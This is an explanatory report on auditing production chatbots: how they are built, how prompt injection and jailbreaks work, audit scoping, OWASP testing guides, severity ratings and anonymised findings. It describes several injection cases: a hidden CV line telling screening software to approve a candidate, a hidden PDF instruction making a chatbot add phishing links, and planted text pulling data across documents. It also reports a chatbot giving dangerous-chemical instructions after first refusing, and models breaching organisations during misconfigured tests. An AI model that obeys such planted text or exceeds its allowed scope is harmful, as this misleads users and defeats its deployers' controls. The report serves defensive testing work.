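# Security audits of production chatbots: scope, typical findings and disclosure practice

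## How a production chatbot is built and who tests it

A production chatbot is a conversational program, built on a large language model, that an organisation offers to its customers or staff. Shops use them to answer delivery questions, and train operators use them to handle simple queries that would otherwise go to human agents. *When AI Meets the Web* (Kaya, Landerer et al., 2025) reports that 10,417 websites carried one of 17 ready-made chatbot plugins in August 2024, and 17,474 did in April 2025. Some of these sites belonged to local governments, universities and international airports.

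Security audits of such chatbots are commissioned from outside specialists, who agree a scope with the organisation that runs the chatbot (the deployer). They then carry out a penetration test, attacking the system with the deployer's permission. They write up each flaw as a finding, with evidence, a severity rating and a proposed fix, and come back to retest. What they look for depends on how the parts of the chatbot fit together and which company controls each part.

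### One question, from browser to log

Suppose a customer of an online shop, already logged in, types "where is my order?" into the chat box.

The chat box is a widget, code that the shop's page loads into the customer's browser. The deployer chose it and a supplier often wrote it, but because it runs on the customer's machine, the customer can change whatever it sends. A check that exists only in the widget therefore protects nothing. The login session is the thing to protect at this end, and the browser usually holds it as a small file called a cookie.

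The widget passes the question to an application server. Kaya and colleagues found two arrangements for this server. With the seven plugins made for WordPress, the website-building software, the shop's own server contacts the model provider, using an API key (a password for metered access) that the shop pays for. With the ten commercial plugins that work on any site, the supplier's server relays the question, and the supplier manages the key and offers the shop a dashboard for a periodic fee. In both cases, attackers have reason to steal the key and the usage allowance it gives access to. When the researchers spot-checked 200 sites, 13 of the chatbots had stopped responding because the owner's OpenAI quota had run out. The cause was probably neglect, but someone could cause the same outage by flooding the chatbot with questions.

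The server now assembles the text that the model will read. It starts with the system prompt, which contains the deployer's standing instructions ("you are the shop's assistant; discuss only orders and products"). The deployer writes these, sometimes from a supplier's template, and nobody else should be able to alter them. Keeping them secret is less important but still matters, because a leaked prompt shows an attacker how the chatbot decides what to say, as Willing (2025) points out about Eurostar's assistant in *Eurostar’s Chatbot Goes Off the Rails, Security Firm Finds*.

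The model also needs the conversation history. Ordinary web requests don't retain earlier messages, so something has to store them and supply them again. This can be the shop's server, the supplier's server, the model provider or the browser. Eight of the 17 plugins used the browser, and Eurostar's chatbot also sent the whole conversation from the browser with every turn. Anyone can edit a history kept in the browser, including the lines attributed to the chatbot, so the server has to verify that it comes back unchanged. Each message also has a role label: "system" for the deployer's instructions, "user" for the customer, "assistant" for the chatbot's replies and "tool" for data from other software. Providers train their models to give the system role the most authority. The application server assigns the labels, so the deployer or the plugin supplier is responsible for applying a safeguard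 that the model provider designed.

The shop's delivery policy may help with the answer, so the server searches a collection of documents and adds the matching passages to the prompt, a step called retrieval. The deployer decides which documents go in, the supplier's software decides how to label them, and a third company often hosts the collection. An attacker might plant text in the collection, or a customer might receive passages meant for someone else. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing*, a public guide from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), counts a test as failed if the search returns a document that the user has no right to see. This applies even when the model declines to use the document, because the data has already crossed the access boundary.

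The text then reaches the model, which typically runs on the provider's machines. The shop can pick a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google and adjust a few settings, but the provider decides how to train it and which safety rules to build in. The shop's stake is the customer data it sends to the provider. The model doesn't have the parcel's location, so it responds with a request to call a tool, in this case the shop's order lookup, and fills in an order number.

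The shop's own code, or a supplier's connector, runs the lookup. This code can reach other customers' addresses and purchases, and can move money if the chatbot also has a refund tool, so it must check that the order belongs to the person who is logged in. *Assessing the Security of AI Chatbots* (Roitburd and Kimmes, 2026), an account of penetration tests by the German firm usd, gives as its golden rule that the model must never have access to more than the user has, and must never itself act as the access restriction. The code returns the result to the model as a tool message, and the model drafts a sentence about the parcel.

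Many chatbots have guardrails, which are filters that the deployer or supplier places before the model, after it, or both. Eurostar's design filtered messages at both points and gave approved messages a cryptographic signature. To protect the approval, the server has to tie it to the exact text that passed. The filter can be a second language model, which Roitburd and Kimmes recommend to lower the odds of a successful attack.

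The widget then displays the answer. If the answer contains web formatting and the deployer's code does not clean it first, the browser may run a script hidden in the answer, with access to the customer's session. This flaw is called cross-site scripting (XSS) and is decades older than chatbots. Eurostar's assistant formatted its answers so that they could link to help articles.

The last component is the log, which the deployer or the supplier keeps. It contains customers' personal details, but it is also the only way to reconstruct an attack. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C advises deployers to record enough to spot suspicious activity. This could include the model's full input and output and every tool call, since failed calls can reveal an attacker who is still refining an attack.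 Few of the plugins that Kaya and colleagues examined recorded close to this much. Most dashboards showed the user's messages and the chatbot's replies but not the retrieved passages that had shaped those replies.

### Why instructions and data run together

Database software once had a similar problem, which programmers solved with parameterised queries. Databases take commands in a language called SQL, and careless code lets a visitor insert a command through a search field. A parameterised query prevents this by passing the visitor's words to the database separately, as data it never executes.

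David C argues that a language model has no slot that keeps the deployer's instructions separate from other text. The application joins the system prompt, the history, the retrieved passages and the question, along with their role labels, into one sequence. The model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) from everything that precedes it. Training can make the model likely to favour the deployer's words over a stranger's, but can't guarantee that it will.

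*Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) tested nine models and found that none had a dedicated mechanism for separating the two. Rewording the prompts and retraining the models did not produce reliable separation without making the models less useful. Those models are old now, and commercial providers have since adopted training that ranks messages by role. Kaya and colleagues measured how often injected text still got chatbots to take on unauthorised tasks, such as writing code. It succeeded in 0 to 25% of cases when the chatbot's plugin kept the roles intact, and in 25 to 100% when it did not. The training therefore helps a good deal, but a deployer can lose much of the benefit by choosing a careless plugin. Even the lower range is poor for a security boundary, since an attacker can try again.

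David C calls such a model an "inherently confusable deputy". In security jargon, a confused deputy is a program with privileges that someone without them can trick into acting on their behalf. If the confusion can't be fully prevented, it makes sense to limit the damage with ordinary code outside the model. The article cites a rule that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. Under this rule, a shop's chatbot could not issue refunds while reading anonymous product reviews.

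Prompt injection is the general name for exploiting this weakness. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary defines it as an attack that exploits the joining of untrusted input to a prompt written by a more trusted party, such as the application's designer.

In direct prompt injection, the user supplies the untrusted text. A customer might tell the shop's assistant to forget about parcels and write a limerick, and it might comply even though its system prompt limits it to orders and products. In indirect prompt injection, the untrusted text is in other material the model reads. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV, invisible to the recruiter, that tells the screening software to approve the candidate. The applicant never uses the software directly. In a shop, the text would probably arrive in a customer review. Once the review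 is in the chatbot's document collection, it can keep distorting answers to other shoppers.

A jailbreak instead targets the model provider's own safety rules. A user who gets a model to produce abuse that its provider trained it to withhold has jailbroken it, regardless of the shop's instructions. Kaya and colleagues distinguish jailbreaks from prompt injection by the number of parties involved. A jailbreak involves only the provider and an untrusted user, while prompt injection also involves the application's developer, who stands between them. The injected request may be harmless in itself.

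Not everyone distinguishes jailbreaking from prompt injection. Willison complained in a blog note, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, that an earlier edition of NIST's guide to attacks on AI had misclassified jailbreaking as a kind of prompt injection. The newer edition, NIST (2025), places both under "direct prompting attacks", but it also describes an attacker who injects a jailbreak to override the system prompt, so one message can be both. The distinction matters to whoever must fix the flaw, because a deployer can remove a dangerous tool from a chatbot but cannot retrain the provider's model. Because usage varies, two testing firms that report how often they find "prompt injection" may be counting different things.

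### Who asks for the test

Several activities pass under the name of chatbot testing. The table gives the usual arrangement for each; individual contracts and programmes vary.

| Activity | Who authorises it | Who pays | Who controls the result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Commissioned audit | The deployer, by contract | The deployer | The deployer |
| Automated scan | The deployer, or a tester working for it | Whoever runs the scan; some tools are free | Whoever runs the scan |
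| Safety evaluation of a model | Usually the model provider | The provider, a public body or a research funder | The provider or the evaluator |
| Bug bounty | The organisation, through published rules | The organisation, for each flaw it accepts | Researcher and organisation, under the programme's rules |
| Unsolicited outside research | Nobody, unless a disclosure programme gives advance permission | The researcher or the researcher's employer | The researcher |

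A scan is often one step in an audit. The tool sends a stored set of hostile inputs and checks the replies for signs of success. In the audit described in Quarkslab's *From prompt to pwned*, the auditors ran a scanner called Spikee and then studied its output themselves. They noticed how the chatbot displayed formatted text, then combined the model's weakness with ordinary web flaws. A stored set of inputs also doesn't account for what a particular business considers unacceptable. In an example from the OWASP AI Exchange guide, a car dealership may not want its chatbot to quote a price, and a tester has to know that to look for it. The guide also recommends running each test several times and giving a success rate for each finding, because the same input can fail once and work the next time.

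A safety evaluation tests the model without the shop's systems connected to it. It can estimate how easily a jailbreak succeeds, but it doesn't test whether the order lookup checks who is making the request. The guide therefore treats conventional penetration testing and AI security testing as separate strategies, and recommends combining them for chatbots with retrieval or tools.

An audit can be hard for outsiders to tell apart from independent research. Willing describes the work on Eurostar's chatbot as a penetration test, and Pen Test Partners, a professional testing firm, carried it out. But Eurostar had not hired the firm, which found the flaws during routine testing, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). The permission came from Eurostar's published disclosure programme, its standing invitation to report flaws. There was no client report to keep private, so the public learned the details.

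Researchers also have less permission to run tests than an auditor with a contract. Kaya and colleagues attacked plugins on their own test site. To learn whether live shops were exposed to indirect injection, they asked the shops' chatbots about reviews that real customers had already posted, rather than planting text themselves.

### What outsiders get to see

The client that commissions an audit normally decides who else may read the report, and confidentiality terms bind the tester. A deployer has little reason to publish its own weaknesses. The public therefore learns about audit findings indirectly, and each source is biased in its own way.

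Testing guides set out what a competent tester should check, but not how often systems fail those checks. Testers' own accounts contain real findings. Roitburd and Kimmes, for example, reproduce requests from actual tests, leaving the clients unnamed and masking the server addresses. However, they picked the examples, do not say how many platforms they tested, and end their article with an offer of services. Some firms pool the findings from all their clients into percentages, which show how common the findings are, but only among companies that buy tests.

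Outside researchers can name the organisation, but they see only the public side of its system. Ross Donald, who found the Eurostar flaws, wrote that his firm still did not know how the company had fixed them. Studies that measure many websites come closest to a census. The study by Kaya and colleagues excludes enterprise products such as Zendesk and Intercom, which they judged less prone to the problems they were studying, so its results mainly describe small organisations. Contracts and disclosure policies show what people who know about a flaw are allowed to say.

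Incident records give the least detail. OECD's *Lenovo AI Chatbot Vulnerability Exposes Users to Cyberattacks* (2025), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, has a machine-written summary of three sentences. It reports that researchers found flaws in Lenovo's customer-service chatbot that could let attackers steal session cookies, and it does not mention any customer losing anything.

Such records can differ widely from professional opinion. In August 2026, OWASP issued a new edition of its list of the ten most serious risks for applications built on language models, which it presents as grounded in thousands of real incidents (OWASP, 2026). *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) reports that practitioners ranked prompt injection first, although it would not have made the list on raw incident counts. OWASP argues that security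 teams work hard against injection, so fewer clean cases reach a public database. That may be right, but the same gap would appear if practitioners overrated the danger, or if deployers with logs as sparse as those Kaya and colleagues saw were failing to notice attacks. Incident counts alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

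## What a commissioned audit covers

Testing guides set out the steps of an audit. Under the OWASP AI Exchange guide, a team agrees on objectives and scope, studies the system, works out who might attack it and how, designs and runs the tests, assesses the risks, plans the fixes and retests. Some firms also post sample reports to attract business.

Two sample reports show what a commissioned audit can produce, and both are sales documents. Tagwercher Web Application Security's *Atlas AI, LLM Security Review* describes a test of an assistant for sales teams made by Atlas AI, a fictional company. A note left at the top of the page calls the report the "single highest-leverage sales asset in the package" and advises attaching it to every cold email. The report shows what a tester offers to do, but its findings are not evidence about any real chatbot. Abacus Group's *Large Language Model and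 Generative AI Penetration Testing Report* (2024) covers a real client's chatbot, which answers questions about transcripts of customer calls. The firm blacked out the client's name.

### Agreeing the scope

The scope has to name the target precisely, because "the chatbot" could mean the widget, the application server, the documents, the tools or the model, and these may belong to different companies. Tagwercher Web Application Security limits its review to the web addresses that serve the Atlas assistant, including document upload and three tools, which send email, create calendar events and update customer records. The OWASP AI Exchange guide tells testers to use the same model version, prompts, tools, permissions and configuration as in production. If the deployer rewrites the system prompt halfway through the test, the earlier results describe a configuration that is no longer in use.

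Testing the live system avoids any mismatch between the version tested and the version customers use, but mistakes can reach real customers. A copy is safer, but its results apply to the live system only if the two match, and it is easy to build a copy without the guardrails or with a tidier set of documents. For this reason, testers following the guide send their inputs through the whole application, including its filters, rather than straight to the model. The Atlas test runs on the live system, in a separate workspace with no customer data. Abacus Group noticed signs that its client's chatbot ran on a development web server, which suggests it was a pilot.

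What testers can check depends on which test accounts they have. Both Atlas accounts belong to ordinary users in the same workspace, so testers can check whether one colleague can read another's conversations. To check whether one customer company can read another's, they would need an account in a second workspace. Abacus Group lists a single ordinary account, so it could test neither. For a shop's chatbot, the minimum would be two customer accounts with an order each, plus a staff account if staff also use the chatbot.

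The client also decides how much of the system's internals the testers can see. Astra's *How to Use the OWASP AI Testing Guide to Pentest AI Applications* has testers settle at the start whether the test is white-box (with access to the internals) or black-box (without it). A black-box test is closer to an outsider's attack, but the testers spend paid time working out what the client could have told them. Many tests fall in between. Abacus Group's client walked the testers through the application's functions and general architecture before they began. In the Atlas report, the tester sees no source code but, for one finding about the email tool, gets a record of requests between the client's own servers. The tester could have seen from the browser alone that an email went out, but not that the server had never requested proof of the user's consent.

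Each tool and document collection needs its own rule. The email tool can point at a test mailbox, and a refund tool can be limited to a test account. For retrieval, the OWASP AI Exchange guide recommends adding a test document by a route an attacker could realistically use, such as a wiki edit or a shared folder. On a live system, somebody has to approve that document and remove it afterwards, or it may turn up in answers to real customers. Tagwercher Web Application Security rules out any test material that would outlast the test window.

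A deployer can authorise attacks only on what it controls. In the ten commercial plugins that Kaya and colleagues examined, messages pass through the supplier's server, so the supplier must also consent to the test. The model provider also receives the hostile inputs and could mistake them for real abuse. The scope section of the Atlas report excludes attacks on the underlying model but doesn't mention consent from the model's provider. A client using the report as a template would need to add that.

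Load limits protect the service and the client's budget. Tagwercher Web Application Security forbids denial-of-service attacks, but one of its findings comes from sending requests for five minutes at the highest rate the assistant allows. Such a load test can be acceptable under this ban if the client has agreed to the rate, duration and a spending cap beforehand.

The parties also need to decide what happens when a test exposes real people's data, since the test may be meant to find such exposures. Abacus Group's testers retrieved one customer's full name, address, date of birth and part of a Social Security number from the call transcripts. Under the stop rule in the Atlas report, the tester stops, keeps the minimum evidence needed to reproduce the problem and tells the client's engineers within two hours. The firm also tests from a single internet address that the client knows in advance,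 so the client can distinguish the test from a real attack.

In 2026, Anthropic's models breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations (Anadolu Agency, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*). Automated testers therefore need limits enforced by software, such as a network rule that lets the testing tool contact only the agreed addresses.

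The provider's training of the model is usually out of scope, since neither the deployer nor its testers can inspect it. The Atlas review also excludes mobile apps, cloud infrastructure, source code, compliance certificates and attempts to trick staff, and the firm does not implement the fixes it recommends. Abacus Group judges that model theft, insecure plugins, supply-chain flaws and poisoned training data pose little risk to its client because the model runs remotely. That reasoning makes sense for theft, since the client holds no copy of the model to steal. It is much less convincing for supply-chain flaws, because remote hosting makes the client more dependent on a supplier that the testers can't examine. The OWASP AI Exchange guide tells testers to list every category they did not test and treat the gap as a finding.

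### The OWASP AI Testing Guide

The fullest public list of tests is OWASP's *AI Testing Guide*, which is separate from the AI Exchange guide. OWASP released version 1.0 in November 2025, according to Srivastava's article *OWASP AI Testing Guide (AITG)* for the testing firm SecureLayer7. The guide contains 32 tests in four layers.

| Layer | Tests |
| --- | --- |
| Application (14) | Prompt injection; indirect prompt injection; leaks of sensitive data; leaks of users' input; unsafe outputs; limits on an agent's behaviour; disclosure of the system prompt; manipulation of embeddings (the lists of numbers that retrieval uses to compare texts); extraction of the model (copying it through repeated queries); biased content; hallucinations; toxic output; over-reliance on AI; explainability |
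| Model (7) | Evasion (altering inputs to mislead the model); poisoning of the running model; poisoned training sets; membership inference (working out whether a record was in the training data); inversion (reconstructing training data from the model's outputs); robustness to new data; goal alignment |
| Infrastructure (6) | Supply-chain tampering; resource exhaustion; violations of plugin boundaries; misuse of capabilities; poisoning during fine-tuning (further training for a particular use); theft of the model during development |
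| Data (5) | Exposure of training data; data theft from the running system; diversity and coverage of datasets; harmful content in data; data minimisation and consent |

A deployer that rents its model can't use all of the guide, because its testers have no training set to check for poisoning and no development copy of the model to protect. Practical DevSecOps describes the guide's three domains as security, privacy and responsible AI, the last of which includes fairness and transparency. A client that wants tests for bias or explainability should check that the quote includes them.

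Commercial audits tend to be narrower. TrustedSec's *AI Penetration Testing Services* describes a mainly manual assessment focused on how the model interacts with the web application and its APIs. This roughly matches the application layer, plus the plugin and resource tests from the infrastructure layer. No test in the OWASP guide has access control in its title, although Srivastava gives one user reading another's conversation as an example of application testing. A conventional penetration test would cover logins and permissions. OWASP still classes the guide as an incubator project, its label for early-stage work.

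The OWASP AI Exchange guide describes how to locate a fault after a failed test by testing each part of the system separately. For the shop's order lookup, the tester first checks that it works as designed and that a customer can see their own order. Next, the tester requests another customer's order directly from the shop's code, without involving the chatbot. If the code returns the order, the code is missing a check, and changing the system prompt will not add it. After this direct test, the tester tries to get the chatbot to make the same request.

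To test retrieval, the tester adds a document containing an instruction, confirms that the search returns it, and then checks whether the model follows the instruction. Without that confirmation, the model might appear to pass only because it never received the document. The tester can also delete the document and check that it disappears from the search index and any stored results.

Long conversations need separate tests because a chatbot that follows its rules in the first exchange may break them by the tenth. If an employee must approve certain actions, the guide has testers check whether urgency or a flood of requests leads that employee to approve something they shouldn't. For chatbots that act through tools, testers also check that an attack can't prevent itself from being logged.

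### The Top 10 as a checklist

Many audits are organised around the much shorter OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications. SC Media lists the ten categories of the August 2026 edition in an article produced in partnership with the OWASP project. OWASP ranked the categories mainly by a vote of practitioners. The right-hand column below applies each category to the shop's chatbot.

| Category | A question for the tester |
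| --- | --- |
| 1. Prompt Injection | Can text from a customer or a document make the chatbot depart from its instructions? |
| 2. Sensitive Information Disclosure | Can a customer obtain personal data or business secrets? |
| 3. Excessive Agency | Does the chatbot have tools or permissions that it doesn't need? |
| 4. Supply Chain | Could someone have tampered with the model, the plugin or another bought-in part? |
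| 5. Data and Model Poisoning | Could someone corrupt the data that shapes the model or its answers? |
| 6. Unbounded Consumption | Can one user run up a large bill? |
| 7. Misinformation | Can a confident wrong answer lead to a wrong decision or action? |
| 8. Hidden Context Exposure | Would the system prompt or the tool descriptions do harm if they became public? |
| 9. Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | Does the search behind retrieval keep customers' data apart? |
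| 10. Improper Output Handling | Does the website clean the chatbot's answers before displaying them? |

A chatbot can pass on all ten categories of OWASP's LLM Top 10 and still be insecure. Six of the eight flaws that Abacus Group found were ordinary web weaknesses, such as outdated encryption settings and missing security headers. The firm classified them under OWASP's older list for web applications. The LLM categories also leave out some of what a chatbot with tools can do. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), the LLM list treats the model as a component of an application, while a separate OWASP list from December 2025 treats it as an actor with tools and a memory. OWASP considers neither list complete.

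Attackers also combine flaws from different categories. In the Atlas report, a planted document injects an instruction (prompt injection), and the email tool acts on it because the server doesn't check for the user's consent (excessive agency). A tester who tests each row separately could record both flaws but miss that an attacker can use the first to exploit the second.

A tick also doesn't show how thoroughly a category was tested. Tagwercher Web Application Security puts all ten categories in scope but gives three of them only "light" coverage. For data and model poisoning, the report records no findings and, in the same table cell, calls the category out of scope for a three-day review. A reader who saw only "no findings" could easily assume the chatbot had no problem there. Respan contrasts the Top 10, a list of risks to be aware of, with OWASP's Application Security Verification Standard,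 a much longer list of specific controls to verify. Items on the longer list are easier to answer with yes or no.

Category numbers may also differ between reports from different years, because the OWASP list's numbering changes. "LLM07" means insecure plugin design in Abacus Group's 2024 report, system prompt leakage in the list's 2025 edition and misinformation in its 2026 edition.

### How many times to run a test

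One successful attack is enough to show that a chatbot has a flaw, but one failed attempt shows very little, because the same input can produce different responses. Conventional software usually responds the same way each time, so one attempt is enough. A language model scores every possible next token, and the software then picks one, often partly at random. A different choice early in the answer can turn a refusal into compliance. NCC Group, a testing firm, shows an injection attempt that fails and then succeeds when the same input is repeated. A tester used to database attacks might have concluded from the first attempt that the application was protected.

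Suppose that an input makes the chatbot misbehave with probability p each time. The chance that n runs in a row all go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. To have at least a 95% chance of seeing the failure, the tester needs this number to be no more than 0.05. Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − p), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

| Chance of failure in each run | Runs needed |
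| --- | --- |
| 50% | 5 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |

To have a 95% chance of seeing a rare failure at least once, an auditor needs about 3/p test runs, where p is the probability of failure on each run. Five runs without a failure are still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate as high as 45%.

The calculation assumes that the runs are independent and that p stays the same. Each run should therefore start a new conversation, with no memory of earlier attempts. If the application reuses stored answers, 29 runs may amount to only one. The assumptions would also fail if a guardrail blocked the account after several suspicious messages or the model changed partway through. The result applies only to the input tested, and an attacker can try other wordings.

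Running a set of 200 hostile inputs takes 5,800 conversations at 29 runs each, and 29,800 at 149. A sensible compromise is to run the whole set a few times and keep the long series for inputs that could expose data or move money. The tools don't necessarily repeat tests automatically. According to Karakun (2026), the scanners Garak and Augustus score each response as a single pass or fail, and Promptfoo, which adapts its inputs to the application, also bases its result on one run. The Atlas report lists Garak and Promptfoo among its tools.

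### What a finding contains

A finding has to include enough detail for the client's engineers to see the problem for themselves and work out what to change. Abacus Group gives each finding a title, an OWASP category, ratings, a summary, the evidence, a recommended fix, references and the affected addresses. It also records whether the testers exploited the flaw or only detected it, and adds a confidence percentage if they only detected it. This distinction is useful because testers sometimes avoid exploiting a flaw when doing so could disrupt the service.

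The Atlas finding on the email tool shows how these parts fit together. The assistant is supposed to ask for a click before it sends an email, but only the browser enforces this. The evidence is a record of the server sending an email with no sign of a click. An attacker could therefore send messages from the user's mailbox. Tagwercher Web Application Security proposes that the server require a single-use token created by the user's click. The token would cover only that email and expire after 60 seconds.

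Neither sample report consistently gives the success rates that the OWASP AI Exchange guide calls for. Abacus Group writes that its testers got an off-topic request through after "some failed attempts", but doesn't say how many. In the Atlas finding on other users' conversations, another user's name appears in two of five attempts. Even if the test had been real, two successes in five would be compatible with a true rate from about 5% to 85%.

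### Rating severity

Most severity ratings combine how much damage a flaw could do with how likely someone is to exploit it. Abacus Group uses ease of exploitation to stand for likelihood:

| Ease of exploitation | High impact | Moderate impact | Low impact |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High | High | Moderate | Moderate |
| Moderate | Moderate | Moderate | Low |
| Low | Moderate | Low | Low |

Only one of the nine combinations of impact and ease of exploitation is rated high. A flaw that could seriously harm the business but takes some custom work to exploit is rated moderate, as is one that is easy to exploit but has a low impact.

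A test's success rate should not be used as the likelihood, because an attacker who can retry freely has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 149 attempts with an input that works only 2% of the time. The OWASP AI Exchange guide tells testers to assume that attackers already know the hostile inputs. On that assumption, likelihood is high wherever the attacker can type to the chatbot directly. For indirect injection, it depends on whether the attacker can plant text unnoticed. The guide also lets a client accept a risk if an alert would bring a fast enough response, but warns against dismissing severe outcomes just because they were rare in the test.

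Tagwercher Web Application Security starts from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a standard the security industry uses for all kinds of software. CVSS scores a flaw from 0 to 10 based on how an attacker reaches it, what access and help the attack needs, and how much it damages the system's confidentiality, integrity and availability.

Chatbot flaws fit this scheme badly. The base score has no field to record that an attack works only one time in ten. It measures damage to systems and data, so it is of little use when a chatbot insults a customer or quotes a price the shop may have to honour. It also doesn't directly measure whether an action can be reversed. For systems that act through tools, the OWASP AI Exchange guide adds four considerations: how much the system can do on its own, whether the effect persists across sessions, whether it can spread to other agents, and whether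 anyone can undo it. OWASP also has an AI Vulnerability Scoring System, one of nine frameworks to which it has mapped the 2026 Top 10, according to Invicti.

Tagwercher Web Application Security can manually move a finding's CVSS rating up or down by one band after considering leaks of customer data, unlimited costs, and damage to the client's reputation or its standing with regulators. The resulting scores are still debatable. The firm rates the leak of the Atlas system prompt as critical, at 9.1, but concedes in the same finding that such a leak "is not, on its own, an exploit". The finding also covers bypassing the assistant's topic limits, but most of its severity comes from making other findings easier to exploit, and those have critical or high scores of their own. OWASP's 2026 category for this flaw ranges from informational to critical, depending on what the exposed material makes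 possible.

### The two sample reports compared

| | Atlas AI report | Call-transcript report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Client | Invented | Name blacked out |
| Time | 12 billable hours over three days in May 2026 | 17 September to 11 October 2024 |
| Test accounts | Two ordinary users | One ordinary user |
| Coverage | The AI assistant only | The chatbot and its web application |
| Findings | Three critical, two high | Four moderate, four low |
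| Rating method | CVSS 3.1, adjusted for the business | Impact and ease of exploitation |

The invented chatbot has the more dramatic flaws, probably because the document was written to alarm potential customers. Tagwercher Web Application Security also leaves findings below high severity out of the written report and passes them on in a call, so the client would have no written record of them.

Some of the numbers are also inconsistent. The Atlas report claims that an attacker could raise costs to between 60 and 120 times those of a normal user, who is assumed to generate 200 tokens a minute. But sixty answers a minute of about 4,000 tokens each would be 240,000 tokens, or 1,200 times the normal rate. The dollar figures in the same finding match the 1,200 multiple. A real client would probably have questioned the discrepancy.

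Abacus Group devotes much of its report to tests that found no problems. The server refused requests with a missing or altered login token, no unexpected services were open to the internet, and the testers could not get the chatbot to reveal a system prompt. These results help the client because they show where the testers looked. The two findings about the model itself were more serious. The chatbot gave instructions for making dangerous chemicals after refusing an earlier version of the request, and the filter that removed personal details from transcripts missed names, addresses and numbers written out as words.

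The firm rated the exposure of customers' personal details as moderate, the same as the missing security header. Tagwercher Web Application Security includes a question about customer data in its ratings, and the answer here would be yes, which could raise the rating by a band. Readers therefore can't compare counts of "critical" or "high" findings between firms without knowing how each firm rates them.

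### What a retest can prove

After the client has made its fixes, the testers check them. Tagwercher Web Application Security includes one retest within 30 days and limits it to confirming that the steps in the report no longer produce the same result. One of the firm's suggested fixes for the leaked system prompt is to flag messages that contain certain stock phrases. A client that blocked only those phrases could pass the retest and still be vulnerable to the same request in different words. Srivastava recommends repeating the original test and then trying related attacks to see whether the fix has dealt with the underlying cause.

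How much a retest can prove depends on where the fix is. If the server now requires a token before it sends an email, the tester can test the fix by sending a request without one. The token check doesn't depend on the model, so the server will still reject such requests after the provider changes the model, as long as nobody changes the code for that check.

A fix that relies on the model's behaviour is harder to confirm. For example, an injection might work in 12 of 20 runs in May and in none of 20 in June, after the deployer has rewritten its system prompt. The improvement is clear, but 20 clean runs are still consistent with the attack succeeding up to about 14% of the time. If the provider also replaced the model between the two tests, the deployer can't tell which change helped, and the problem might return with the next model. The testers could rerun the attack on the old model with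 the new prompt, if the provider still offers that model. Otherwise they could restore the old prompt on a copy of the system and run the attack against the new model.

Because models change often, Escape's *LLM security testing* recommends turning each proven finding into a regression test, which the deployer reruns automatically after every change. Srivastava suggests retesting whenever the model or its instructions change, and at regular intervals, such as every quarter, even if neither has changed. Stored tests go out of date as attackers find new methods, so the OWASP AI Exchange guide has testers review their selection of inputs each time. The retest in the Atlas report does not include a search for new flaws, which the firm sells as a separate engagement.

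## How the recurring flaws arise: accounts from commissioned tests

Testing firms sometimes publish real findings without naming the client. Kroll's *Uncovering LLM Vulnerabilities* (2026) outlines five client projects. Kroll says it completed over 100 assessments involving generative AI in 2025. A firm that sells testing is likely to pick striking cases, and because the clients are anonymous, outsiders cannot check the details or ask whether the fixes worked. Such accounts can show that a flaw occurs and how it arises, but not how common it is.

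Some accounts also describe the original system only indirectly. Quarkslab attacked a client's live service, then rebuilt it for publication as an imaginary medical assistant called FailMed AI, using a custom model because the original was no longer available. Kulkarni's *The LLM Security Audit Nobody Wants to Do*, a personal blog post, describes an in-house test rather than a commissioned one and doesn't name the company or the product. It gives more detail on causes and fixes than most commercial accounts, but readers have to take it on trust. A few clients have let testers name them, including Perplexity, ExpressVPN and the operator of Singapore's Changi Airport.

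The flaws in these accounts fall into nine overlapping groups.

| Flaw | Usual cause | Possible consequence | Main fix |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt injection | The model reads strangers' text alongside its instructions | False answers, leaks, unwanted actions | Limit what the model can reach and do; add filters to lower the odds |
| Exposed system prompt | The browser handles the prompt, or the model repeats it | Attackers learn the rules or rewrite them | Keep the prompt on the server and secrets out of it |
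| Permission decisions left to the model | The server runs a tool without checking the user's rights | Users reach other people's data | Check the user's rights in code at every tool call |
| Missing access control | The server accepts any valid ID number | Users read or change others' chats, files or assistants | Check permissions on every request |
| Output displayed as active content | The page runs code contained in a reply | Stolen data or login sessions | Clean replies before displaying them |
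| Overpowered tools | The assistant inherits a broad account | One injection does much more damage | Remove permissions the task doesn't need |
| Retrieval across boundaries | The search covers text the user may not see | Private data turns up in answers | Apply the user's permissions to the search |
| Wrong or off-purpose answers | The model goes beyond its sources or its role | Harm to users, legal trouble | Tie answers to approved sources and test realistic conversations |
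| Uncontrolled cost | Nothing reliably limits use | Large bills, outages | Set limits per user and overall |

Roitburd and Kimmes report that usd's testers most often found three kinds of flaw on chatbot platforms: prompt injection, missing access control and SQL injection, in which an attacker inserts a command into a database query. Of these, only prompt injection is specific to language models.

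### Prompt injection

On one platform that usd tested, users could upload documents for the chatbot to draw on. The analysts uploaded a PDF containing an instruction, invisible to human readers, to include a link in answers, and the chatbot then did so. An attacker could use this to show the platform's users a phishing link.

The application made the attack easier than necessary. According to Roitburd and Kimmes, it added the text of the uploaded PDF to the system prompt. This gave a stranger's document the same authority as the developer's instructions. Labelling the document as ordinary data would have made the attack less likely to succeed.

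Kulkarni's team tried something similar on a document assistant for financial firms, using synthetic data. They hid an instruction in one report for the model to include details from other documents in the same session, and the model did so about 40% of the time. The application kept each user's session separate, so the details went only to the person who had uploaded the documents. To exploit this, an outsider would also need a way to get the data out, such as an email tool.

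The team responded by stripping hidden data from uploads, standardising their formatting and scanning them for instructions. It also stopped putting documents from different uploads into the same model input. Separating documents is more dependable than scanning them, because a model can't repeat a document it hasn't received, while a scanner has to recognise each new attack.

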